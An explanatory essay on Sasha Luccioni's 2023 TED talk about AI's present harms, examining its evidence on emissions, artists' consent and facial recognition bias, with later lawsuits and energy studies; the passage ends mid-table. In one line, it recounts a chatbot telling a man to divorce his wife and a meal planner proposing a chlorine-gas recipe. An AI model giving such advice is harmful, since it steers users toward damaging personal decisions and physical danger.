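# Sasha Luccioni's "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think": the talk, its evidence and the replies

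## The talk and the argument it makes

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who studies AI's effects on society and the climate. She spoke at the TEDWomen conference in Atlanta in October 2023, when she was climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (2023), she argued that worry about AI ending humanity draws attention away from damage AI already does, and she presented tools that expose some of that damage. Since May 2026 she has been chief scientific officer of the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm she co-founded.

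The conference ran from 11 to 13 October, according to the dates its editorial director, Pat Mitchell, gave beforehand. Luccioni probably spoke on the 13th, because TED's *Moving on up*, a notice of the final day, lists "the real threats of AI" among that day's subjects. TED released the recording in late October, and it appeared on YouTube on 6 November. Luccioni reports on her website that it reached a million views in January 2024. That May, the American broadcaster NPR gave her a segment of its TED Radio Hour, *ChatGPT vs. the climate* (2024), which dealt with emissions, one of the three harms in the talk.

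An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training fits the parameters to a body of data before the model is released. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT, is a model that works with text.

Existential risk means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, and in this debate people mostly use the term for extinction through AI. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as emissions, use of people's work without consent, and discrimination. The first term sorts outcomes by how bad they are and the second by when they happen, so many outcomes would fit neither, such as mass unemployment ten years from now.

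Luccioni came to the subject through climate change. In 2018, while working as an AI researcher at the bank Morgan Stanley, she felt "more and more climate anxiety" and a gap between her job and her values, she told Kwong, Barber and colleagues (2025) in *How Tech Companies Could Shrink AI's Climate Footprint*. She quit, and says in a statement from Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montréal, that she arrived there in 2019. She did postdoctoral research under the institute's founder, Yoshua Bengio, before moving to Hugging Face, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*.

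### The letters of 2023

In the talk Luccioni mentions "letters being written" to prevent doomsday. Two public warnings had made news that year.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, and the institute lists Bengio first among the prominent signatories. The letter does not use the word "extinction". It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. It also called for new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, an auditing and certification system, liability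 for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection" in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She thought it drew everyone's attention to hypothetical powers and harms of language models and offered a vague, ineffective remedy. She wanted action on harms "here and now", such as more transparency about training data and capabilities, or laws on where and when people may use the models. In a WIRED essay that April, she again asked for transparency, and for audits by outsiders. The letter's demands also included audits, so the two sides were closer than "misdirection" suggests. They disagreed about the pause and about which harms the public should be thinking about.

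Other researchers shared her complaint. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the first work the letter cites, replied that the harms were about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about "too powerful AI". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told his followers that the long-term concerns were valid, but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Bengio defended the pause at a press conference that week, saying governments needed the time to understand, audit and verify the systems.

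On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up the discussion. Unlike Luccioni, who thought extinction got too much attention, the center thought it got too little. But the center did not dismiss nearer dangers. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* quotes a supporter as saying that governments must "also" confront extinction as they grapple with misinformation and malicious use.

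### From the email to the reply

Luccioni opens her talk with an email from a stranger, who told her that her work in AI was going to end humanity. She then runs through the year's headlines, some cheerful (new molecules for medicine, the fake picture of the Pope in a white puffer coat) and some dark (a chatbot that told a man to divorce his wife, a meal planner that proposed a recipe with chlorine gas). She says talk of doomsday went on "in the background". She does not know what will happen in 10 or 20 years, "and nobody really does", but she does know that AI is doing damage now. It contributes to climate change, its developers train it on art and books without the creators' consent, and its use can lead to discrimination against whole communities. She argues that people should track these effects, disclose them, and build tools that make AI easier to understand.

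She takes climate first. She reminds the audience that the "cloud" is made of metal and plastic and uses vast amounts of energy. Her example is BLOOM, an open language model from BigScience, a project of about a thousand researchers. A study she led estimated that training it emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide. She says technology companies do not measure or disclose such figures, so the known cases are probably only a small part of the total. Meanwhile, models keep growing because the industry believes "bigger is better", and companies are putting them into phones, search engines and fridges. About a third of the way through the talk, she first contrasts the two concerns, saying people should discuss current impacts "instead of focusing on some future existential risks". The tool she presents for climate is CodeCarbon, open-source software that estimates the energy use and emissions of running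 code.

Luccioni then turns to artists and authors, who have struggled to prove that developers trained models on their work. Have I Been Trained, a search tool from the company Spawning, lets them look for their work in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion links to captioned web images. The artist Karla Ortiz found her work there, and she and two other artists used this as evidence in a class action for copyright infringement.

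The talk's last topic is bias. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, noticed that AI systems failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then found that common facial recognition systems did far worse on women of colour than on white men. Such errors are dangerous when police use these systems. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was accused of carjacking because of a false match. Luccioni's own tool, the Stable Bias Explorer, lets anyone compare how image generators depict people in different professions. She says that "sadly" nobody has yet used it to help write a law.

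Luccioni argues that companies could use the measurements to pick models that emit less or respect copyright, legislators could base rules on them, and ordinary users could choose models they trust. Measuring shows how bad the problems are and gives people a place to start, though she does not promise a cure for bias, copyright disputes or climate change. At the end she returns to the email, which she had answered by saying that focusing on future existential risks is "a distraction from its current, very tangible impacts" and from the work of reducing them. She tells the audience that AI is moving quickly, "but it's not a done deal".

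### The argument in premises

Without the examples, the argument comes to this:

1. Nobody knows what AI will do in 10 or 20 years.
2. AI does measurable harm now.
3. Focusing on existential risk distracts from that harm and from the work of reducing it.
4. Tools that measure the harm let companies, legislators and users act on it.

So attention should go to present harms and to tools that measure them.

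Luccioni's argument does not require extinction to be impossible, or even unlikely. TED's blurb, however, opens with "AI won't kill us all", a flat prediction that she never makes. She says only that the future is unknown, and hopes that better tools will make later models "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". The joke shows how little patience she has with the worry, but it leaves the possibility open. TED also states as fact that AI is "infringing copyrights", while Luccioni speaks of use without consent and of a lawsuit over infringement, so refuting the blurb's claims does not refute the talk.

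Not knowing the future supports Luccioni's conclusion less than it seems to. Someone who cannot say what AI will do in 20 years cannot rule out the worst outcomes either, and might take that as a reason to study them. Her case for working on present harms instead needs an unstated assumption, that effort does the most good where people can measure a problem and see whether they have reduced it. That assumption has much in its favor, but it suits recurring harms, such as false matches in a police database, much better than a catastrophe that could happen only once.

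Luccioni's argument depends most on her claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this is the claim she supports least. A person who fears extinction can also agree that AI does harm today and that measuring the harm helps, and can install CodeCarbon. The two concerns conflict only if attention, money or law-making is limited and talk of extinction takes some of it away from present harms. Whether that happens is a factual question, and Luccioni offers no figures on it. Her own description of the news, which puts doomsday in the background, gives the claim little support.

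The artists' lawsuit is a good example of measurement leading to action, but Luccioni concedes that the Stable Bias Explorer has not been used in legislation. Moving from measurement to action also requires access to the model. An outsider can run CodeCarbon alongside an open model such as BLOOM, but not alongside one that a company keeps on its own servers, so much depends on what companies disclose.

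### Small models and the Sustainable AI Group

Two years later Luccioni was no longer agnostic. In *We're doing AI all wrong. Here's how to get it right* (2025), a talk from a TED Countdown event in New York, she cited the predictions that AI will transform humanity's future and that it will end humanity, and said that "both of these statements are wrong". In her view, both distract from the real issue, which is that companies build AI at the expense of people and the planet. She gave no argument against the prediction of extinction itself. She now treated hopes of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a distraction as well as fears about AI, and she linked those hopes to the race for ever larger data centres.

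She calls the companies in that race "Big AI", after Big Oil, and accuses them of the same tactics: using ever more resources, building ever bigger, and telling the public that this is unavoidable. One of her examples is xAI's data centre in Memphis, where residents were suing over air pollution from its gas turbines.

Luccioni's remedy is smaller models. An LLM that can answer anything uses more energy per answer than a model built for a single task, up to 30 times more for simple questions in a study she led. The smallest model in Hugging Face's SmolLM family has 135 million parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as the large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and SmolLM models can run on a phone or in a web browser. Luccioni also argues that as costs rise, fewer organisations can afford to build leading models, which leaves a handful of firms to decide how the technology develops,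 whereas cheaper models let smaller companies compete. She adds that a language model is the wrong tool for much climate work. Rainforest Connection, for example, detects illegal logging by sound, using models small enough to run on old mobile phones powered by solar panels.

Luccioni said that the small models keep "the same level of performance". That is too strong as a general claim, though it is easy to believe for her running example, naming the capital of Canada. She was more careful in a later interview, WIRED's *What It Will Take to Make AI Sustainable* (May 2026), where she recommended a simple, cheap model for searching company documents and a more complex one for deep research.

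In the second talk, Luccioni also described AI Energy Score, a project in which she and her colleagues tested more than 100 open models and rated each from one to five stars for energy efficiency. The big companies declined to have their models evaluated this way. She said that no law required them to take part and that the EU's AI Act had so far brought in only voluntary disclosures.

Her new firm tries to influence the same companies through their customers. Luccioni founded it with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce. She told Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, that market demand may influence providers more than criticism alone, because they will eventually respond if enough buyers ask where the electricity comes from. According to Latitude Media's *Can enterprise AI customers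 influence Big Tech’s energy strategy*, the firm will begin by mapping where clients use AI and estimating the environmental impact, and it plans tools that send each task to a suitably efficient model. BetaKit reported that the founders also intend to publish open studies and work on reporting standards. They chose Montréal partly for political reasons. Luccioni thought a firm like theirs would struggle to get started in the United States, and called Canada "still a safe space" for such work.

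Luccioni does not ask clients to give up AI. "It's not about not using AI," she told WIRED. "I think we're past that." She acknowledged to Goldman that efficiency alone may not solve the problem while total demand for computing keeps rising. She also told WIRED that a single query may be no big deal. She wants the energy figures even if they turn out to be tiny, ideally from a small meter in ChatGPT or Claude that shows how much energy each conversation used.

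## Energy and emissions: how they are measured and how large they are

Most of the climate figures in the talk rest on one multiplication:

emissions = energy used × carbon intensity

Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kWh runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour. Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2-equivalent emitted for each kWh generated on a given grid. CO2-equivalent expresses an amount of any greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) counts a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, because it causes 25 times as much warming over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

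The carbon intensity of electricity varies by location. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* gives 24 g/kWh for Vermont and 893 g/kWh for West Virginia, so the same program emits 37 times as much in West Virginia as in Vermont.

### How CodeCarbon makes its estimate

CodeCarbon runs alongside a program and by default takes a power reading every 15 seconds. It multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results to get the energy used. Some readings are measured and others are estimated. For graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing in AI, the software reads the power from the device. For the central processor (CPU), it uses energy counters built into the chip if the operating system allows access. If not, it usually takes the processor's rated power and scales it by how busy the processor is. Most machines have no counter for memory, so CodeCarbon estimates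 the number of memory modules and assumes about 5 watts for each.

It then needs the carbon intensity of the local grid. It looks first for a figure for the cloud provider's region, then live grid data, then a state or provincial average, then a national one. If it finds none of these, it uses a world average of 475 g/kWh. The results file does not record which figure was used, so a reader could not tell from it whether a run in Vermont had used the world average, which would make the emissions estimate about 20 times too high.

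The software does not separately count disks, network traffic or cooling. Users can enter a multiplier for a data centre's overhead, but the default adds none. The software also leaves out emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested the energy half of the estimate by comparing CodeCarbon with an energy meter on a workstation running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models but was consistently 20 to 30% too low. Errors were much larger when the models ran on the CPU alone. The test used a single machine, and a data centre would have overheads of its own. CodeCarbon's own *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a wider range for its fallback method, with CPU estimates from 60% below the chip's own counters to 190% above them. These CPU errors matter less for AI work on GPUs,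 because the largest part of the reading is measured directly. CodeCarbon is good enough to compare two models on the same machine, and if it uses the right electricity grid, its totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

### BLOOM's 25 tonnes

Luccioni and colleagues estimated the talk's main figure without CodeCarbon. They could not track power throughout BLOOM's training, so they multiplied 1,082,990 hours of GPU time by 400 watts, the chip's rated maximum, to get 433,196 kWh, or 433 megawatt-hours (MWh). The computer was in France, where they put the carbon intensity of electricity at about 57 g/kWh, which gives emissions of 24.7 tonnes.

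This covers only the electricity for the GPUs. The researchers added 14.6 tonnes for the power that servers draw when they are on but idle, and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the servers and GPUs, which they spread over six years of use. The total of 50.5 tonnes may be somewhat high. The study's two electricity figures add up to 690 MWh, but the researchers also measured the cluster's total draw during training, including cooling and networking, at 200 kilowatts, or about 568 MWh over 118 days. This figure is lower, probably because the GPUs ran below their rated maximum, and using it would bring the total down to about 44 tonnes.

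Neither total includes the trial models that the BigScience team trained first. GPU electricity for the whole project caused 66 tonnes of emissions, just over a third of which came from the final model.

BLOOM's emissions were low partly because it used electricity from the French grid. At 385 g/kWh, a US average that AI researchers used around that time, the same 433 MWh would have caused 167 tonnes of emissions, nearly seven times as much.

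The grid also explains most of Luccioni's claim that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, emitted 20 times more. The BLOOM study lists 1,287 MWh for GPT-3. That figure comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, and it already includes 10% for data-centre overhead, which BLOOM's 433 MWh does not. Without the overhead, the comparison looks like this:

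| | BLOOM | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for training | 433 MWh | 1,170 MWh | 2.7 |
| Carbon intensity | 57 g/kWh | 429 g/kWh | 7.5 |
| Emissions | 25 tonnes | 502 tonnes | 20 |

On the same grid, GPT-3 would have emitted 2.7 times as much as BLOOM. Patterson and colleagues assumed the US average of 429 g/kWh for Microsoft's data centre. In the talk, Luccioni follows the comparison with a complaint about ever bigger models, but these two are almost the same size, at 175 and 176 billion parameters. The figures better support the talk's advice to run models on renewable energy.

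Luccioni also said the training used as much energy as 30 homes in a year and emitted as much as driving a car five times around the planet. The figure of 30 homes is low by American standards. Axios' *What AC, AI and Vegas' Sphere tell us about energy* (2025) equates 36 megawatts with 36,000 homes, or one kilowatt per home. At that rate, 433 MWh would supply 49 homes for a year.

Five drives around the planet are harder to reconcile with 25 tonnes. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) equates emissions of 1,594 grams with driving 4.1 miles in an average petrol car, or 389 grams a mile. At that rate, 25 tonnes is about two and a half trips around the planet, and five trips would emit 48 tonnes. Luccioni may have based the comparison on the 50.5-tonne total, or assumed a car about twice as efficient.

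### Where "14 times more carbon" comes from

*Power Hungry Processing* was the first study devoted solely to the energy used for inference across many kinds of model. Luccioni and colleagues took ten common tasks, such as classifying text, summarising it and generating images, and for each task chose the eight suitable models with the most downloads on Hugging Face. They added eight multi-purpose models, which they tested on three of the tasks. Each of the 88 models answered 1,000 queries from each of three datasets per task, and the team repeated every run ten times. They ran the models on Nvidia GPUs in an Amazon data centre in Oregon and measured the energy use with CodeCarbon.

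On average, classifying 1,000 texts took 0.002 kWh, generating 1,000 short texts took 0.047 kWh, and generating 1,000 images took 2.9 kWh. The least efficient image generator used about half a smartphone charge per image. Energy use depended more on the kind of task than on the size of the model.

The "14 times" probably comes from a comparison near the end. A small model built to judge whether a text is positive or negative emitted 0.32 grams per 1,000 queries. BLOOMz-7B, a multi-purpose model with seven billion parameters, emitted 4.67 grams when it classified text, 14.6 times as much. If that is the source, Luccioni's example of a knock-knock joke does not fit, because the small model can only classify text, not write jokes.

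The gap also depends heavily on the task. On a set of science questions, multi-purpose models emitted about 10 grams per 1,000 queries, compared with 0.3 grams for the most efficient specialised model. For summarising, multi-purpose models emitted 20 to 30 grams and specialised ones 4 to 10. Specialised models had a clear advantage when the answer was a label or a short passage from a given text, and a smaller one when the model had to write. Multi-purpose models were also more accurate on average at classifying text, so using a specialised model to reduce emissions can mean losing some accuracy. Luccioni and her co-authors drew a narrower conclusion than the one in the talk. They saw no convincing case for using large generative models for well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation.

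### What a prompt costs

The best-known energy figures for commercial chatbots come from the companies themselves. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) reports Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median Gemini text prompt and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query. The research group Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

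BLOOM needed much more. When Luccioni and colleagues ran it on a rented server for 18 days, it used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each. Roughly three quarters of the energy went into keeping the model in memory. Commercial servers are far busier. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and Adolf explains that a single reading can serve 32 users as well as one. Energy per answer therefore falls steeply as more people share a machine. The models in *Power Hungry Processing* handled queries one at a time, so its results are a poor guide to how much energy a busy chatbot uses per answer.

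Even at 0.3 Wh each, prompts soon use more energy in total than a training run like BLOOM's, which used 433 million Wh, as much as 1.44 billion prompts. ChatGPT's login page had 1.7 billion visits in October 2023, according to *Power Hungry Processing*. At one prompt per visit, ChatGPT would have used more energy that month than BLOOM's training did.

But the energy used for training has grown too. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimate that OpenAI used 32.8 million kWh to train GPT-4. That is enough energy for about 109 billion prompts, or more than three months of use at a billion prompts a day. Inference makes up a large share of the total, though the share varies by company. Luccioni and colleagues cite a Google study that put inference at 60% of the company's energy use for machine learning, and a Meta publication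 that put it at about a third of the carbon footprint.

In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and two co-authors argued that transparency has declined as models have grown, leaving users with little or no information about the resources they consume. The prompt figures provide only some of that information. A median doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use, and those requests could account for most of the total. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use by September 2026.

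Outsiders can measure the energy use of open models, as Luccioni and her colleagues did for the AI Energy Score. Developers can submit more models to its public leaderboard, according to ESG Today's *Salesforce, Partners Launch Energy Ratings for AI Models*. Researchers at the University of Michigan run a similar leaderboard and offer software that companies can use on their private models. Neither project can measure a closed model without its owner's help.

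The Sustainable AI Group, Luccioni's new firm, tried to get around this with a public dashboard, the *CLEER Dashboard*, which it released on 29 September 2026. For the CLEER method, the researchers measured the power use of open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. They then matched each closed model to the open models that performed most like it, and used those models' measurements to estimate its energy per token. The dashboard applies these estimates to typical chat and coding sessions, with the same number of tokens for every model. It also counts idle capacity, cooling, and the emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre, most of which CodeCarbon leaves out.

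The main result, Heatmap reported, is that larger models, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as the same companies' smaller models, Haiku and Terra. That gap is much smaller than 14 times, but these are all general-purpose models, so anyone who doesn't need the largest one can save energy by using a smaller one. A model that needs more tokens for the same job will use more energy than its ranking suggests.

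Nobody outside the companies can check the estimates. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that if the companies think the estimates are wrong, he hopes they will "prove it with some actual data". Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's own data, found that an earlier outside estimate for one of the company's research projects was 88 times too high, because the outsiders had misunderstood how Google ran the experiment.

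The dashboard's carbon figures need more caution than its energy figures. The default setting, which users can change, is for a data centre that burns gas on site, at 640 g/kWh. That suits a site like xAI's in Memphis, but it is nearly twice the current US average of 350 g/kWh.

### A small share, growing fast

Luccioni lists climate first among AI's present harms, and the obvious objection is that AI's emissions are small. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each uses 5.5 kWh a year. On the average US grid, that causes about 1.9 kilograms of emissions, as much as driving five miles.

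AI's share of global electricity use and emissions is also small. Data centres used 1 to 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022 and caused about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, according to figures that Luccioni and her colleagues themselves cite, and AI accounted for only part of that. The International Energy Agency put data centres' share of electricity at about 1.5% for 2024. Economists at the University of Waterloo and Georgia Tech concluded in a 2025 study that AI's extra energy use would barely change national or global totals, though it could matter a great deal near the power plants that supply it.

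Given these figures, an ordinary user need not feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question. Luccioni largely agrees, and told WIRED that a single query may be no big deal. Her better argument is about total use. A billion prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each would need only 12.5 megawatts, about a third of what one standard NTT data centre is designed to supply, so short text prompts cannot be the main reason for the current building boom. Training, image and video generation, and agents that work through long tasks must account for much more of the demand. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, reports spending nearly $6,000 on tokens in six months, which is a very different kind of use from asking 50 short questions a day.

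The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world total. In the United States, forecasters expect data centres to account for half of all new electricity demand over five years, according to a news report quoted in a University of Chicago podcast.

Data centres also burden the places where they are built. An NTT executive told Axios that a rack of computing equipment used to draw three to five kilowatts, but that a rack for AI draws 120 kilowatts, as much as 120 homes. A town with a new data centre may face more air pollution or strain on its grid even if the global percentage barely changes. These local effects are perhaps the strongest reason to call the harm "tangible", but the talk gives only totals for whole models and does not make this argument.

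For a while, better efficiency largely offset the growth in computing. Patterson and colleagues noted in 2021 that global data-centre energy use had risen by only 6% over a period beginning in 2010, while computing capacity grew by 550%. A year later, Patterson and co-authors predicted in a paper's title that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink".

Morand and colleagues estimated the energy use and emissions of 234 AI models and found that both grew exponentially between 2012 and 2025, although chips became much more efficient. They estimate that GPT-4 produced about 15,000 tonnes of emissions and used some 25 times as much energy as GPT-3. They see this growth as a sign of a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains lead to more use and so save less than expected, or nothing. For example, companies can spend the savings on training a larger model. Efficiency and total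 energy rose together, as they would in a rebound, but this does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because competition might have driven companies to build larger models anyway. Either way, efficiency gains have not been enough to bring emissions down.

The distinction matters more for Luccioni's own remedy, smaller models. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) argues that making models cheaper to run can encourage people to try and deploy more of them, including many adapted copies of open models, whose energy use developers rarely record. It proposes that developers report energy, water and emissions in a standard form for every copy. Small models reduce emissions when people use them in place of large ones, but there are no records yet of how often that happens.

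## Artists' consent and biased systems: what the tools show

To address consent, people first need to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular picture. Have I Been Trained, the search tool Luccioni recommends, gives them only part of the answer, and artists have gone to court to get the rest.

### What a search of LAION-5B can prove

LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION released in 2022, contains only image links and captions, so developers download the images themselves. It links to images from Getty Images, Flickr and Pinterest, and LAION did not ask the copyright holders for permission, according to PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022).

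Have I Been Trained searches by similarity. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists. The tool converts the user's picture or search term into such a list and shows the entries with the most similar lists. PetaPixel's writer searched for one of his own published photographs and got a match with "97% similarity". Another search turned up more pictures from the same shoot.

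A high score could also come from a similar picture by someone else, so the artist still has to look at the result. If the picture is theirs, the hit proves that it is in the dataset, but not that a particular model learned from it. Willison explains in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* that Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, mainly on the part of LAION-5B with English captions and gave extra weight to images with high scores for beauty. A picture with a French caption could therefore be in LAION-5B without having been used to train Stable Diffusion. Finding nothing proves even less, because developers also use other datasets. A search also can't show whether any use of the picture was unlawful.

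When Luccioni searched for herself, the first two results showed her at events where she had spoken, and the rest were probably other women named Sasha. She thinks this may explain why an image generator often gives her bikini models, some with three arms, when she asks for a woman named Sasha. This is plausible, since generators learn from captions what tends to go with a name. Her example also shows that consent is a problem for anyone who has put a photograph online, not only for artists.

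### The artists' lawsuit

Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. That October the judge, William Orrick, accepted Andersen's search results as support for her belief that Stability AI had used her work, and let her main copyright claim proceed. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reports that he dismissed other claims, including those over unfair competition and the right of publicity. He also dismissed Ortiz's copyright claim because she had not registered her works. Ortiz's search results, which Luccioni had presented as crucial evidence weeks earlier, could not make up for the missing registration. Ortiz is now back in the case as one of eight plaintiffs.

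The search results helped the artists most by getting their case to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), by January 2026 Runway, which was added as a defendant later, had delivered more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data, and Stability AI had delivered about 100 terabytes in more than 260,000 files. The artists complained that Stability AI would not explain which files belonged to which models, and the company replied that it had supplied the data as it stores them. The artists also said discovery had revealed further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

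Film studios have obtained similar access. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). This is far better evidence than a similarity score, but getting it takes a lawsuit, and other artists cannot search it.

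PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the artists' case has no trial date. Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether it can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. The plaintiffs believe the class has millions of members. They argue, among other things, that the model is itself an illegal copy, a theory that depends on whether it contains their works in some form. Britain's High Court rejected a similar theory in November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

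### Opting out

Spawning also let artists use the tool to flag pictures they wanted developers to leave out. Luccioni says in the talk that Hugging Face had partnered with Spawning to create ways of opting in and out. According to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*, Stability AI agreed to take requests made by 3 March 2023 into account when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.

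The opt-out requests covered about 80 million images, roughly 1.4% of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that only about 40,000 of them came through the search tool Have I Been Trained. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock.

Under an opt-out, developers can treat silence as permission, even from artists who have never heard of LAION and whom a consent requirement would protect. To keep their work out, artists have to learn that the dataset exists, find each picture, including copies that other people posted, and object before training starts. An objection does not remove anything from a finished model, and it works only if the developer chooses to respect it. Stability AI has not published the list of images it used for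 Stable Diffusion 3, so artists who opted out cannot check whether it kept its promise to leave their work out.

The search is also much less useful now. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Even a perfect search of web links from 2022 would reveal little about a model from 2026.

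Many artists now try to keep their work from being used to train AI without their consent. Patringenaru, of the University of California San Diego, describes a survey of 203 visual artists in which close to 80% had tried to do this. Two-thirds had used Glaze, software that slightly alters an image to make its style harder for AI models to copy, and 60% had cut back on what they share online, which reduces their audience.

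The EU's AI Act goes further than the tool could by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The summary will not tell an artist whether a particular picture is in the data.

### Whether training needs consent at all

Developers argue that training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use under United States law, which allows some copying without permission. To decide whether copying is fair use, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

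The developers have a serious case. A model extracts general patterns from the pictures it learns from, such as how light falls on metal, and its purpose is to make new pictures from these patterns, not to show people the originals. Copyright protects a particular picture but not a style, and human artists also learn from other people's work without asking. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt made part of this argument in October 2026, after EVOX Productions sued them over about 104,000 car photographs. They said that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer at the time of the talk, is also a defendant.

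Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but they disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated works counts as harm under copyright law. The writers who sued Anthropic had warned of "an explosion of works" that would compete with their books. Judge William Alsup held that such competition does not count if the new works copy nothing, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, thought that a flood of machine-made works could count. He ruled against the writers in that case because they had offered too little evidence of this harm, but said that training AI on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. The disagreement matters to illustrators, who mainly fear that clients will use a generator instead of commissioning new pictures, rather than that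 it will reproduce old ones.

Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate sites. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had stored more than seven million of these books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The company paid because of how it had obtained the books, so the settlement does little for an artist whose pictures were openly available on the web.

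In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, holding that it was not fair use to train a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court cases. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the question remains open for image generators. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Getty's American suit over more than 12 million photographs is going ahead.

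If the developers win these cases, Luccioni's statement that they used art without consent will still be true, but artists will need new laws or the goodwill of companies to get anything in return.

### Faces and false matches

Luccioni defines bias as AI models encoding patterns and beliefs that can represent stereotypes, racism or sexism. This definition fits image generators well. A facial recognition system that fails on some faces is more like a faulty instrument, though it can still have discriminatory effects.

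Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured such failures in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. A year or so after the first test, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the same companies again. The error rates were:

| | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
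|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

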